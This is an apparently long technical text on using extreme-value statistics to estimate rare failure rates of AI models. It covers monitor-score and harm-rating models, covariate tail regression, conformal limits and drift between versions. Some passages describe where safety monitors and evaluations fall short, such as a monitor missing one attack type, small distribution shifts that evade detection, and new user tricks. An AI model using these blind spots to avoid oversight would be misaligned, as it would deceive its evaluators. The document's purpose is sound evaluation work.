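Suppose a small classifier monitors a chat model's replies, and an evaluator has 10,000 replies with both a monitor score (X) and an expert rating of harm (Y). A reply counts as a failure if its harm rating is above the level that one reply in 10,000 exceeds. The evaluator wants to know how often replies are failures when their monitor score is at the level that one reply in 10,000 exceeds, but only about one of the 10,000 replies has a score that high.

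We assume that the two measurements are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6 so that we can check the answer, but the evaluator doesn't know this distribution. The top 5% of monitor scores give 500 pairs. Without sampling error, the fit gives about a = 0.38 and b = 0.33.

On the common scale, the one-in-10,000 level is −ln(0.0002) = 8.52 for both variables. At X = 8.52, aX is 3.24 and X^b is 2.03. If the simulation draws a residual of 1, Y is 3.24 + 2.03 = 5.27. About one reply in 390 has a harm rating above this level, so the reply is not a failure. A failure requires a residual of at least (8.52 − 3.24)/2.03 = 2.6. About 3.1% of the residuals are that large, so this is the estimated failure rate for replies with X = 8.52.

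The table gives the results for this and two more extreme questions.

| Monitor score at | Harm rating above | Model's estimate | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-10,000 level | 1-in-10,000 level | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1-in-1,000,000 level | 1-in-10,000 level | 13% | 14% |
| 1-in-1,000,000 level | 1-in-1,000,000 level | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The estimates are accurate even though the fitted b is well below its theoretical limit of 0.5. Heffernan and Tawn stress that the residuals need to be stable over the range the evaluator uses, whether or not the parameters have reached their limits. The evaluator should therefore plot the residuals against X and repeat the fit with higher thresholds.

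By comparison, a reply at the one-in-20 monitor level has a 21% chance of a harm rating above the one-in-20 harm level. Assuming this chance stays the same at higher levels would overstate the first answer in the table nearly sevenfold.

Sampling error would make a real estimate less accurate. The 3.1% comes from about 16 of the 500 residuals, which gives a relative error of about 25%, and uncertainty in the fitted slope adds a similar amount. The simulation also can't produce a residual larger than the largest one observed, so it can't reliably estimate conditional probabilities much below one in 500.

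The evaluator can save money by having the experts rate mainly replies with high monitor scores, since the fit uses only those. For example, the evaluator could run the monitor on a million replies and send the experts a random sample of the top 5%. Selecting replies by monitor score doesn't bias the estimated relationship between harm and monitor score, though selecting them by suspected harm could. The experts would still need to rate a random sample of all replies to establish the overall distribution of harm.

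The model covers only failures with high monitor scores. In this example, about 18% of failures have monitor scores outside the top 5%. To include them in an overall failure rate, the evaluator needs a separate estimate for low monitor scores. Heffernan and Tawn handle such joint events by dividing them according to which variable is most extreme and fitting a separate conditional model for each variable.

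### Tests on simulated data and air pollution

Heffernan and Tawn tested their method on 200 simulated data sets of 5,000 cases each, using the top 10% of each set. For two normal variables with a correlation of 0.5, they estimated the level that both would exceed with a given probability. The table shows the errors in their estimates.

| Probability that both exceed the level | Conditional model: median error (range of 95% of estimates) | Method that assumes asymptotic dependence: median error |
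|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.6% (−10% to +7%) | +28% |
| 1 in 100 million | −0.1% (−25% to +12%) | +32% |

On this scale, probability falls exponentially as the level rises, so small errors in the level correspond to large errors in probability. An error of 10% at the one-in-10,000 level corresponds to a factor of about 2.5 in probability, and an error of 25% at the one-in-100-million level corresponds to a factor of about 100. The method removes a large bias, but extrapolating four orders of magnitude further out can still be very inaccurate.

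They applied their method to daily measurements of five air pollutants in the centre of Leeds between 1994 and 1998. They fitted separate models for winter and early summer, using the top 30% of values for each pollutant. In winter, nitric oxide, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles appeared to be asymptotically dependent, but no other pairs did in either season. This is consistent with cold, still weather trapping vehicle emissions near the ground.

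The model matched the data well within the observed range. On winter days when nitric oxide was above its 95% quantile, the average particle level was 105.8 micrograms per cubic metre in the data and 105.0 in the model. Above the 99% quantile, the model's average rose to 132. Ozone fell instead, from an overall winter average of 20 parts per billion to about 8. A method that required all the pollutants to be high together could not have estimated this decrease.

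Heffernan and Tawn removed several of the most extreme observations, including values around Bonfire Night, when fireworks cause high pollution. They report that this affected the tails of individual pollutants but not the estimated dependence between them. They also ignored the remaining dependence between successive days. An AI evaluator should be especially careful about removing outliers, since an unusual cluster of high scores may come from the failure that matters most.

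### Criticisms and repairs

A single line with residuals around it may not describe two different kinds of extreme event. Richard Smith raised this problem when Heffernan and Tawn's paper was first discussed. Smith (2006), in slides also titled *A conditional approach for multivariate extreme values*, gives an example in which Y is the larger of X and an independent variable, apart from a constant. When Y is extreme, X is also extreme half the time and ordinary the other half. Heffernan and Tawn replied that other models of multivariate extremes have the same difficulty.

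For an AI system, this could happen if the monitor recognised one type of attack but not another. Some of the most harmful replies would then have very high monitor scores and the rest ordinary ones. One of Heffernan and Tawn's simulations has a similar mixture. The theoretical values are a = 1 and b = 0, but the second group of cases distorted the fit, which gave a = 0.11 and b = 0.78. The Student distribution also splits this way. With 4 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, when one variable is extremely high, the other is extremely low about 13% of the time.

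A plot of the residuals against X can show two groups if both are common enough. Rohrbeck and Tawn acknowledge that mixtures remain a limitation and point to a 2021 extension designed for them. An evaluator who can identify the types of attack can also fit each type separately.

The separate conditional models may also be inconsistent. The chance that both the monitor score and the harm rating are extreme can be calculated from the model of harm given a high monitor score or from the model of the monitor score given high harm, and the two answers may differ. Heffernan and Tawn argue that the differences should be small because both models come from the same data, and the differences were small in their simulated example. They also found that forcing the two models to have the same parameters made estimates much worse when the true dependence was asymmetric. Smith still considered inconsistency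 a potential problem in 2006. *Model-based inference of conditional extreme value distributions with hydrological applications* (2018) notes that later work offers several ways to reduce it, but the standard model does not guarantee consistency.

Heffernan and Resnick proposed a more formal version of the theory in 2007 that does not require the variables to be on the same scale. *Conditional Extreme Value Models* (Drees and Janßen, 2016) later gave counterexamples to several results about it. In one of them, Y is equally likely to be exactly 1 or to approach 2 as X grows. One scaling shows both groups of values, while another shows the values near 2 in detail but loses almost all information about the others. Both scalings satisfied the conditions then in use, so the limit was not unique.

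Rohrbeck and Tawn reworked these counterexamples with both variables on the Laplace scale, as in the first step above. This made the limit in the example unique, although half the cases still end up infinitely far below the line. Their results support putting the variables on a common scale first but don't solve the mixture problem. The Laplace scale, which Keef and colleagues introduced in 2013, also treats high and low values symmetrically, unlike the Gumbel scale of the original paper, so negative dependence no longer needs a separate formula.

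Even with the correct limiting parameters, joint extremes can become rarer at a different rate under the model than under the distribution it approximates (*Extremal Characteristics of Conditional Models*, 2022). An evaluator who mainly wants the probability that two scores are both extreme should therefore compare the model's estimate with the observed frequency at several lower levels.

The remaining difficulties are about estimation. *Bayesian Uncertainty Management in Temporal Dependence of Extremes* (2015) criticises the stepwise fit as inefficient and develops a Bayesian alternative. Heffernan and Tawn compute uncertainty intervals by refitting the whole model to resampled data, but they keep the thresholds fixed, so the intervals omit the uncertainty from choosing the thresholds. Adding more variables is also harder than it looks from the formula, because such fits typically use about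 a hundred observations, according to *Data-driven modeling of multivariate stochastic trajectories* (2025), which is very few for estimating the joint distribution of many residuals.

The model is still in regular use. *Sequential Design for the Efficient Estimation of Offshore Structure Failure Probability* (2025) applies it to the storm conditions that could destroy an offshore structure. *Beyond Linear Diffusions* (2025) uses the same relationship to help generative models produce realistic outputs for rare values of a condition.

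## Modelling the tail as a function of input features

The Heffernan–Tawn model is for conditions that are extreme. For ordinary conditions, such as a conversation in Welsh or an agent task with 50 steps, the evaluator can fit a generalized Pareto tail whose parameters vary with the input's features. This method requires no assumption about the joint distribution of the features and the score, so it still works when the elliptical method fails.

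### Letting the threshold and scale depend on the input

The basic model has five steps:

1. Choose a share ζ, such as 5%, and estimate the threshold u(x) that this share of inputs with features x exceed. There are plenty of scores near this level, so ordinary quantile regression is good enough.
2. For each input i that scores above its own threshold, calculate the excess yᵢ.
3. Choose formulas for the parameters, such as ln σ(x) = a + bx. The logarithm keeps the scale positive. The tail index γ can be one number for all inputs or have its own formula.
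4. Find the coefficients that maximise −Σ[ln σ(xᵢ) + (1 + 1/γ(xᵢ))·ln(1 + γ(xᵢ)·yᵢ/σ(xᵢ))].
5. Calculate the level that a share p of inputs with features x exceed:

q(x) = u(x) + (σ(x)/γ(x))·[(ζ/p)^γ(x) − 1].

Suppose an agent's risk score tends to rise with the number of steps in a task, and a score above 12 is a failure. The evaluator fits a threshold that is linear in the log of the number of steps. The fitted scale is log-linear, and the fitted index is 0.1 for all task lengths.

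| Steps in the task | Threshold u | Scale σ | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.80 | 1 in 66,000 |
| 32 | 3 | 0.98 | 1 in 13,500 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.20 | 1 in 3,300 |

The estimate for 32 steps uses information from shorter and longer tasks, so it doesn't need many tests of exactly that length. The varying threshold also matters, because with a fixed threshold of 4, only about 0.5% of the ten-step tasks would supply an excess, and the fit would mostly describe long tasks.

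The simplest models make the tail's parameters linear functions of the input features. *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (Velthoen, Dombry and colleagues, 2021) traces these models to Davison and Smith (1990). Later versions use a sum of smooth curves instead, one for each feature.

### A data budget for 20 groups

How much the index should vary depends mainly on the amount of data. Suppose an evaluator scores 100,000 inputs, split equally among 20 topics, and sets each topic's threshold so that 5% of its inputs exceed it. That gives 5,000 excesses, or 250 per topic. By the formula (1 + γ)/√m, an index near zero estimated from one topic has a standard error of about 0.06.

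If all 20 topics share one index but keep their own thresholds and scales, all 5,000 excesses can be used to estimate that index. The table shows how much this improves the estimate of the level that one input in a million exceeds, when σ = 1 and the true γ is zero. The correct level is then 10.8 above the threshold.

| | Separate index for each topic | One shared index |
|---|---|---|
| Excesses used to estimate γ | 250 | 5,000 |
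| Standard error of γ | 0.063 | 0.014 |
| Standard error of the one-in-a-million level | 3.1 | 1.0 |

With a separate index for each topic, the evaluator would need about a million scored inputs to achieve the same precision. Most of the error with a shared index comes from estimating each topic's scale from 250 excesses.

The gain depends on the topics having the same index. Suppose 19 of them have γ = 0 and one has γ = 0.1, and the shared estimate is zero. The forecast for the topic with γ = 0.1 is then about 12.0 above its threshold, but the correct level is 19.5 above. About 19 in a million of that topic's inputs would exceed the forecast, instead of one in a million.

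The data would probably not reveal the problem. Even if all 20 topics had the same index, the highest of the separate estimates would be about 0.12 above the true value on average, so an estimate of 0.1 for one topic would not be unusual. A better check is to divide each estimate's difference from the average by its standard error, square the results, and add them up across all 20 topics. If the indices are equal, the total averages 19 and exceeds 30 about 5% of the time. But one topic with a true index of 0.1 raises the average total by only two or three, so this test would usually miss it too.

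### Extrapolating from moderately high quantiles

A second approach fits quantile regressions directly, without a generalized Pareto likelihood. Victor Chernozhukov set out the theory for linear models in 2005. At levels with many observations above them, the estimated coefficients are approximately normal in large samples, so the usual confidence intervals apply. At levels with only a few observations above them, the estimates follow a different distribution that is harder to work with. The theory assumes that the tails at different values of x have the same shape, and so the same tail index.

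In 2012 Huixia Wang, Deyuan Li and Xuming He used regressions at moderately high levels to forecast more extreme ones. Their method is for heavy tails and works roughly as follows:

1. Fit linear quantile regressions at a series of levels, for example those that 5%, 4.9%, 4.8% and so on of scores exceed. Stop before the regressions become unstable.
2. For the features x of interest, read off the fitted quantiles. They take the place of the highest scores in an ordinary sample.
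3. Apply the Hill estimator to them, by averaging the log-ratios of the higher quantiles to the lowest one, Q₀(x). This gives γ̂(x), which the evaluator can average over all inputs to get a common index.
4. If a share p₀ of scores exceed Q₀(x), estimate the level that a smaller share p exceed as Q₀(x)·(p₀/p)^γ̂(x).

This approach shares two weaknesses with the Hill estimator: it assumes a heavy tail, and its estimates change if a constant is added to every score. Suppose that, for some kind of input, the fitted model puts 5% of scores above 6 and 1% above 9. The estimate of γ from these two levels is ln(9/6)/ln 5 = 0.25. The forecast for the level exceeded by one score in 100,000 is then 9 × 1,000^0.25, or about 51. An exponential tail through the same two quantiles gives about 22, and the two quantiles alone are not enough to determine which forecast is right.

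Pickands's estimator avoids both problems by using differences between quantiles. It needs the levels that shares p, 2p and 4p of scores exceed:

γ̂(x) = ln[(Q_p(x) − Q_2p(x))/(Q_2p(x) − Q_4p(x))]/ln 2.

Equal differences give γ = 0, and the index can also be negative. However, the estimate is noisier because it depends on only three fitted quantiles.

The linear form can also be wrong, as it is for heavy-tailed elliptical data. Gnecco and colleagues left the method of Wang, Li and He out of their comparisons because it was not flexible enough for the patterns they simulated.

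### Forests, boosting and neural networks

With many features, an evaluator rarely knows which formulas relate the tail parameters to x. Machine-learning methods can learn this relationship while still using the generalized Pareto distribution to extrapolate.

**Forests.** A decision tree repeatedly splits the data on one feature at a time, so that similar inputs end up in the same group, or leaf. A random forest grows many trees on random parts of the data. In the extremal random forest of Gnecco and colleagues, each test input gets a weight w(x, xᵢ) that is large if it often shares a small leaf with x. The method then chooses σ and γ for that x to minimise

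(1/ζ)·Σ w(x, xᵢ)·[ln σ + (1 + 1/γ)·ln(1 + γyᵢ/σ)] + λ(γ − γ₀)²,

where the sum covers the inputs above their thresholds. The last term pulls γ towards a common value γ₀, usually the index fitted to all the excesses together. A larger λ makes the index vary less. This offers a compromise between 20 separate indices and a single shared one.

They tested it on the weekly wages of 65,023 American men in their forties from the 1980 census, using age, education, race and ten columns of random numbers as features. In one fit, the scale rose sharply at about 15 to 16 years of education, while the index stayed between 0.22 and 0.24. That fit used 3,251 men and the top 20% of wages, or about 650 excesses. An index estimated from all 650 would have a standard error of about 0.05, so separate estimates for each level of education would have varied by much more than 0.02 by chance. The narrow range therefore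 shows how strongly the method smooths the index and is only weak evidence that the true index is constant.

They checked the forecasts by fitting the models to about 3,250 men at a time and counting how many of another 29,000 earned less than their predicted quantiles. At high levels, the counts for the extremal forest and a boosting method stayed close to the expected ones. An ordinary quantile forest did well at the 90% level but soon got worse at higher levels, because it can only return values already in the data.

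The boosting method of Velthoen and colleagues starts with the same σ and γ for all inputs, then adjusts them for each input in small steps. At each step, it takes a random sample of the excesses and calculates how the fit would change if each input's σ or γ were slightly higher. It fits one small tree to the results for σ and another to those for γ, then adds a small fraction of each tree to the current model. The evaluator decides when to stop by checking the fit on held-out excesses. Setting the depth of the γ trees to zero gives all inputs the same γ.

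In simulations with 2,000 observations, only one of 40 features affected the score. Boosting with all 40 features had a typical error similar to that of a smooth-curve model with only four. The true index was constant, and allowing more complex trees made the forecasts worse.

Velthoen and colleagues also forecast extreme rainfall at seven Dutch weather stations, using 3,256 days of data and 16 features from the weather forecast and the calendar. Here the index γ did seem to vary. The day of the year was the most important feature for γ at six of the seven stations, with heavier tails in summer and autumn. A model with constant parameters fitted the excesses less well. But if the forecasts of the 99.95% quantile were correct, rainfall would exceed them on only one or two days per station, so the data can't confirm them directly.

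They checked the fit by converting each excess to

eᵢ = ln(1 + γ(xᵢ)·yᵢ/σ(xᵢ))/γ(xᵢ).

If the model is right, these values follow a standard exponential distribution whatever the features are, so the evaluator can plot them all together. Separate plots for each important kind of input are also useful, because errors in opposite directions could cancel in the combined plot.

**Neural networks.** A network can be trained to predict σ and γ from the features by maximizing the generalized Pareto likelihood. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, used a network of this kind because it had performed best in an earlier comparison on the same simulated data. Even with 5,000 training observations, new values exceeded its predicted quantiles more often than they should have.

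This can happen even when the forecast errors average zero. Suppose the tail is exponential with σ = 1, and the forecast is too high by 1 for half the inputs and too low by 1 for the rest. Scores then exceed the forecast at 0.37 times the intended rate for the first half and 2.72 times the intended rate for the second, so the average rate is 54% too high.

**Forests for block maxima.** *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* (Vidagbandji, Berred and colleagues, 2025) divides the data into blocks and keeps only the highest value in each. It then fits the generalized extreme-value distribution, the standard model for maxima, using forest weights and a similar penalty on the index. This method is useful when only maxima are available, such as the worst score from each day of testing.

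The first simulation divided 90,000 observations, each with 40 features, into 2,250 blocks of 40 observations. At the 99.95% level, the mean absolute error was 24.9 with the tail model, compared with 71.8 and 68.7 for two forests without one. The median errors were much closer, at 25.5, 31.7 and 31.1, so a minority of very bad forecasts caused most of the difference in the means.

The paper's formula gives a quantile of the highest of 40 observations, but the simulation behind these figures compares it with the quantile of a single observation. Even a perfect estimate of the quantile of the maximum would miss the single-observation quantile by about 25 on average at the 99.95% level and about 11 at the 99% level. The reported errors are 24.9 and 12.4, and the latter is about twice the average true quantile at the 99% level. The results may show that the method extrapolates maxima better than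 the other forests do, but they don't show that it can forecast the quantile of a single score.

If all the inputs in a block had the same features, an evaluator could correct for this by using the (1 − 1/n)^40 quantile of the maximum to find the level that one score in n exceeds. But in the simulation, each block contains inputs with different features, and the method records only the features of the highest-scoring input. Low-risk kinds of input then enter the data only when their scores are unusually high, which makes them look more dangerous than they are. Evaluators who have all the scores should use the excesses instead.

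### Rarer events and unfamiliar inputs

These models can extrapolate to rarer events and to feature values that the test set doesn't contain, but extreme-value theory supports only the first. For fixed feature values x, the generalized Pareto limit gives a reason to extend the fitted tail beyond the highest observed score. No such theorem describes how the threshold, scale or index changes with x.

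In the earlier example, suppose the longest test tasks have 100 steps but the deployed agent will also run tasks with 1,000. Extending the fitted formulas gives a threshold of 6, a scale of 1.8 and a failure rate of about one in 355. A forest can't extend a trend, so it would predict the same rate for the new tasks as for the longest test tasks, about one in 3,300. Both models could fit the test data equally well, so the ninefold difference comes entirely from how they extrapolate beyond 100 steps.

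The formal results have the same limit. Gnecco and colleagues prove that their estimates of σ and γ approach the true values as the sample grows, but only for an x inside a region where the data have no gaps. They also assume that the threshold is known, that the excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, and that γ is positive, which excludes the light tails common among AI risk scores. The boosting and block-maxima papers contain no such proof.

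The test set can also lack certain combinations of features, even when each feature is within its tested range. For example, it may include short conversations in Welsh and long ones in English, but no long ones in Welsh. A model that adds the effects of language and length will still give a forecast for long Welsh conversations, although no test has checked whether the effects are additive. Before relying on any forecast for x, the evaluator should count the test inputs that resemble x on all the important features at once, and test more of them if there are almost none.

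### Conformal limits at extreme levels

Conformal prediction adjusts a model's forecasts using data that the model was not trained on. For an upper limit on the risk score, the standard method has three steps:

1. Set aside n calibration inputs, and subtract the model's predicted quantile from each one's score.
2. Sort these differences from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the share of scores allowed to exceed the limit.
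3. Add that difference to the predicted quantile for every new input.

The new score then stays below its limit with probability at least 1 − α, however inaccurate the model is. This requires only that the calibration inputs and the new input be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

At extreme levels the limit becomes infinite, and therefore useless. With 1,000 calibration inputs and α = 1/10,000, for example, it would have to be the 1,001st smallest of only 1,000 differences. Pasche and colleagues solve this by fitting a generalized Pareto tail to the differences. They set the limit at the upper end of a confidence interval for a slightly more extreme quantile, because the fitted quantile itself is often too low in small samples. If the interval contains the (1 − α₁) quantile with probability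 at least 1 − α₂, the new score stays below the limit with probability at least (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂). Setting both α₁ and α₂ to about α/2 gives the required 1 − α.

This guarantee is weaker than the usual one because it holds only if the confidence interval is correct. For α = 1/100,000, the method needs a 99.9995% confidence interval for the 99.9995% quantile. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) therefore describes the method's coverage as asymptotic and dependent on certain assumptions.

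Both versions also average over things that an evaluator may want to keep separate, such as the choice of calibration set. With 10,000 calibration inputs and α = 1/1,000, the standard method's true exceedance rate is between 5 and 16 in 10,000 for nine out of ten calibration sets.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the inputs. Suppose 10% of conversations are in Welsh and α is 1/1,000. Scores could exceed the limit in 1 in 100 Welsh conversations and never in other languages, and the guarantee would still hold. The correction can't fix this because it adds the same amount to every prediction, so how well the limit works for each kind of input depends on the underlying model. An evaluator can get a guarantee for each language by calibrating them separately, but then has fewer calibration inputs per language.

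The coverage guarantee of a two-sided interval limits only the total miss rate across both tails, so nearly all the misses could be above the interval's upper end. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) controls the miss rate in each tail separately, but its intervals are slightly wider. When only high scores matter, a one-sided limit is simpler.

Pasche and colleagues tested their method with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration points and values of α from 1/1,000 to 1/100,000. Their preferred confidence interval, based on the profile likelihood, had the required average coverage in every heavy-tailed scenario when the underlying predictions were exactly right. With the neural network's predictions, coverage fell slightly short only at the most extreme level with the largest calibration set. Even a badly specified linear model gave enough coverage after the correction,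 although the limits for particular inputs would have been poor. With normal noise, the limits were higher than necessary. At α = 1/100,000, the calculation ran into numerical problems in 85% of trials with 1,000 calibration points, and hence 50 excesses, but in none with 10,000 points.

They then forecast the next day's flow of the river Aare in Bern, with ten years of calibration data and a 38-year test period. They left out the data after 1999 because the river's behavior had changed substantially. The standard method gave infinite limits at the two highest confidence levels, while the new method gave finite limits that the flow exceeded less often than allowed. At the highest level, α = 1/10,000, a correct limit would have only about 1.4 exceedances in 38 years. If days were independent, a limit exceeded twice as often as intended would still have a 23% chance of passing the test, so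 the result is weak evidence that the method works at that level.

### Choosing between a common index, a varying index and the elliptical route

A sensible starting point for AI risk scores is to hold the index γ constant and let the threshold and scale vary with the input. This allows different kinds of input to have very different failure rates, and the data budget shows how much precision it adds. Velthoen and colleagues note that researchers commonly assume a constant γ because it is hard to estimate.

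Letting the index vary makes sense when there is reason to expect different tails and enough data to measure them. For example, scores on one topic may approach an upper limit while scores on another don't. By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.1 between two groups takes about 1,570 excesses in each. The budget of 100,000 inputs would therefore be enough for three broad groups, but not 20. With more features than that, a penalty like the one in the extremal forest is safer than leaving the index free. The evaluator can choose the penalty's strength by how well the model fits held-out excesses, but these mostly come from common inputs and moderate levels.

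The elliptical approach needs the least data about the condition, but Usseglio-Carleve's method works only for heavy tails and continuous variables. Topic and language are categories, so they can't be part of an elliptical distribution, but another classifier's rating could be. The method is worth considering when there are one or two such ratings and the data pass the checks on radius and direction.

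An evaluator can also check the elliptical forecast by fitting a generalized Pareto regression to the same data, with one index for all ratings and a scale that can vary with the rating. With one conditioning variable and a pooled index of 1/3, the elliptical formula implies a conditional index of 1/4 at every rating and a spread that grows as the rating moves away from its centre. If the fitted index is close to 1/3, or the fitted scale doesn't change with the rating, the elliptical forecast is probably wrong and the regression is the better choice.

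## Allowing for change over time and dependence between runs

A regression on input features still assumes an input will get the same distribution of scores next month as it does today. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that even beta-test data does not account for changes over time. The table lists the main things that can change after an evaluation.

| What changes | What the developer can observe |
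|---|---|
| Model version | The company that trains the model knows, but a business that rents access may not |
| System prompt, filters and tools | Whoever runs the product can log each change |
| The judge that scores outputs | The evaluator knows, unless the judge is another company's model |
| Users | Languages, topics and conversation lengths give a partial picture |
| Attackers who adapt | Usually little before an attack, because they can practise elsewhere |

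*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) adds a change that is easy to overlook: longer prompts can make outputs worse even though nobody has altered the model.

### Evidence of drift in deployed models

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT responds to delusional and conspiratorial ideas, using another model to play the user. When they tested the same model name twice through the programming interface, two months apart, its behavior completely reversed. ChatGPT-4o also showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the programming interface as in the chat window, so a failure rate measured through one may not hold for the other.

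Differences between named versions can be just as large. In *DelusionEval* (2026), GPT-4o's rate of discouraging violence was 7%, while GPT-5.4's was 51%.

Smaller changes are hard to distinguish from random sampling variation. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests a silent infrastructure change as the cause, but a single failure could also be chance. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often one version gives different answers to the same prompt. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported self-disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0% when they compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023. It also criticizes the drift studies it reviews, none of which states the resolution of its measurement.

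*RADE* (2026) suggests running successive versions on the same requests and recording how often the type of outcome changes, for example from a refusal to an answer. If two runs of the old version produce different types of outcome on 3% of requests, a 3% difference between versions is no evidence of drift.

All these studies concern fairly common behavior, and comparisons of this size would miss most changes in rare failures. Suppose an update turns one refusal in 10,000 into a failure. The failure rate could rise from one in a million to about one in 10,000, but a test set of 1,000 requests would have a 90% chance of containing no affected request.

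### Small shifts that matter in the tail

Even if evaluation and deployment scores have nearly the same distribution, the forecast may not hold. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in both KL divergence and Wasserstein distance (the average distance we would have to move the scores to turn one distribution into the other), yet have an arbitrarily large gap at the depth that a large enough deployment reaches.

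In their construction, the evaluation scores are exponential with scale 1, so one in a million exceeds 13.8. In deployment, two inputs in a million come from a new kind whose scores are higher by 23.8. At least one deployment input in a million therefore exceeds 23.8, compared with one evaluation input in 22 billion. But the KL divergence between the two score distributions is below 0.00004, and the Wasserstein distance is below 0.00005. By the 3/n rule, the evaluator would need about 1.5 million deployment inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the new kind.

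A bound on the tail itself is more useful. If scores above a high level are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in evaluation, the evaluator can use the forecast for ρn inputs in place of the forecast for n. In the earlier worked example of the Gumbel-tail method, setting ρ = 10 would raise the forecast for 100,000 inputs from 13% to 26%. This corrects for the shift but not for other errors in the forecast. It also requires a reason to believe the bound, which the evaluator won't have for a kind of input that nobody has tested.

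Schwarzer and Niekum also measured the effect of a shift in their password game. They fitted the forecast to 44 prompts from the mildest family of attacks and used it to predict the worst of 891 prompts from the other families. The mean squared error was 3.08 without the shift and 13.83 with it, which means the typical error rose from 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

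A correction learned from other passwords with the same shift reduced the squared error to 1.18. A developer who has seen how earlier test sets differed from real traffic could make a similar correction, but only if the next test set differs in a similar way.

### Rescaling the tail to current conditions

Financial analysts have long dealt with a more regular kind of change, in which calm and turbulent periods alternate. The standard method comes from McNeil and Frey (1999), in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, which a finance journal published in 2000. In finance it goes by the name of conditional extreme-value theory. It treats each day's loss as

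xₜ = mₜ + sₜ·zₜ,

where mₜ is the level expected from the past, sₜ is the expected spread, and the residuals zₜ are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

The first step is to model the level and spread. McNeil and Frey make the level proportional to the previous day's value and use a GARCH model for the spread:

sₜ² = a + b·(xₜ₋₁ − mₜ₋₁)² + c·sₜ₋₁².

A large surprise raises the next day's spread, and the effect then fades. The coefficients are estimated by maximum likelihood as if the residuals were normal, which still gives reasonable estimates when the residuals aren't normal.

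The second step is to calculate the residuals, zₜ = (xₜ − mₜ)/sₜ, and fit a generalized Pareto tail to the highest ones. The earlier quantile formula then gives z(p), the level that a share p of residuals exceed.

Rescaling this to the current state gives the forecast for the next day:

xₜ₊₁(p) = mₜ₊₁ + sₜ₊₁·z(p).

For 1,000 days of the Standard & Poor's share index, McNeil and Frey set the threshold so that 10% of residuals exceed it and obtain u = 1.215, σ = 0.568 and γ = 0.224. The one-in-100 residual is then 2.93, compared with 2.33 under a normal distribution, and the one-in-1,000 residual is 5.79, compared with 3.09.

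As an example of the rescaling, suppose a = 0.02, b = 0.1 and c = 0.88, with losses in percent. Suppose also that the expected level is zero and today's spread is 1%.

| Loss today | Spread tomorrow | Level exceeded on 1 such day in 100 | Level exceeded on 1 such day in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.96% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 1.84% | 5.4% | 10.7% |

One bad day nearly doubles the forecast, although the tail of the residuals hasn't changed.

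McNeil and Frey tested the method on five price series, refitting it every day to the previous 1,000 days of data. The table shows how often losses exceeded the forecast one-in-200 level.

| Series | Expected | Two-step method | GARCH, normal residuals | GARCH, Student residuals | Tail fitted to raw losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P index | 37 | 43 | 63 | 45 | 50 |
| DAX index | 26 | 24 | 44 | 32 | 36 |
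| BMW shares | 26 | 29 | 57 | 18 | 31 |
| Dollar–pound rate | 16 | 21 | 41 | 21 | 21 |
| Gold | 17 | 18 | 33 | 20 | 11 |

Across three levels and five series, a binomial test never rejected the two-step method. It rejected the model with normal residuals in 11 of the 15 cases and the tail fitted to raw losses in three. The total counts understate the raw-loss method's weakness, because its failures tended to come several in a row during turbulent periods, when an accurate forecast mattered most.

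The test also never rejected the model with Student residuals. The backtest is therefore strong evidence for using a changing spread and heavy-tailed residuals together, but weaker evidence for the generalized Pareto fit. A second test checked the average size of the losses beyond each forecast level. In 4 of the 15 cases, these losses were significantly larger than the two-step method predicted.

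Even the one-in-200 level is within the range of the data, since about five of the 1,000 residuals in each window exceed it. The backtest supports the rescaling, but it doesn't test extrapolation to one in a million.

McNeil and Frey recommend the conditional forecast for the next few days, and the unconditional tail for longer-term questions, such as how large a loss to expect once in five years. A developer deciding whether to release a model for six months also has a longer-term question. The conditional forecast would be more useful for deciding whether to tighten the filters tomorrow.

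### Applying the method to model scores

The two-step method suits a stream of scores whose level or spread changes gradually while the shape of the tail stays the same. Successive replies in one long conversation might behave like this. When the replies go to unrelated users, one reply's score is little help in predicting the next, so it makes more sense to estimate the level and spread from all of a day's scores.

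In the chat-model example from the first section, a failure is a score above 12, and an exponential tail gives a failure rate of about one in 300,000. If the level of the scores drifts up from 0 to 0.5 and the spread from 1 to 1.1, a failure requires a standardized score of (12 − 0.5)/1.1 ≈ 10.5. The failure rate rises to about one in 64,000, nearly five times as high, although the drift would look minor on a chart of average scores.

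The method does not help with a new kind of failure. Suppose users discover a trick that appears in one conversation in 10,000 and pushes the score to around 12, so that half of these conversations fail. The failure rate rises to about one in 19,000. But the average score rises by only about 0.001 and the spread by less than 1%, and the old residuals contain no examples of the trick, so the rescaled forecast barely changes.

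A model release can cause a similar problem. McNeil and Frey assume that the series is stationary, meaning that the spread varies from day to day but the rules that govern it stay the same. A new model can change those rules suddenly.

### Time-varying tails and new releases

*Estimating and Forecasting Conditional Risk Measures with Extreme Value Theory*, a review of the finance literature, describes two alternatives to fitting residuals. The first estimates a threshold that moves over time and fits a tail to the excesses over it. The second keeps the threshold fixed and lets the tail's parameters vary.

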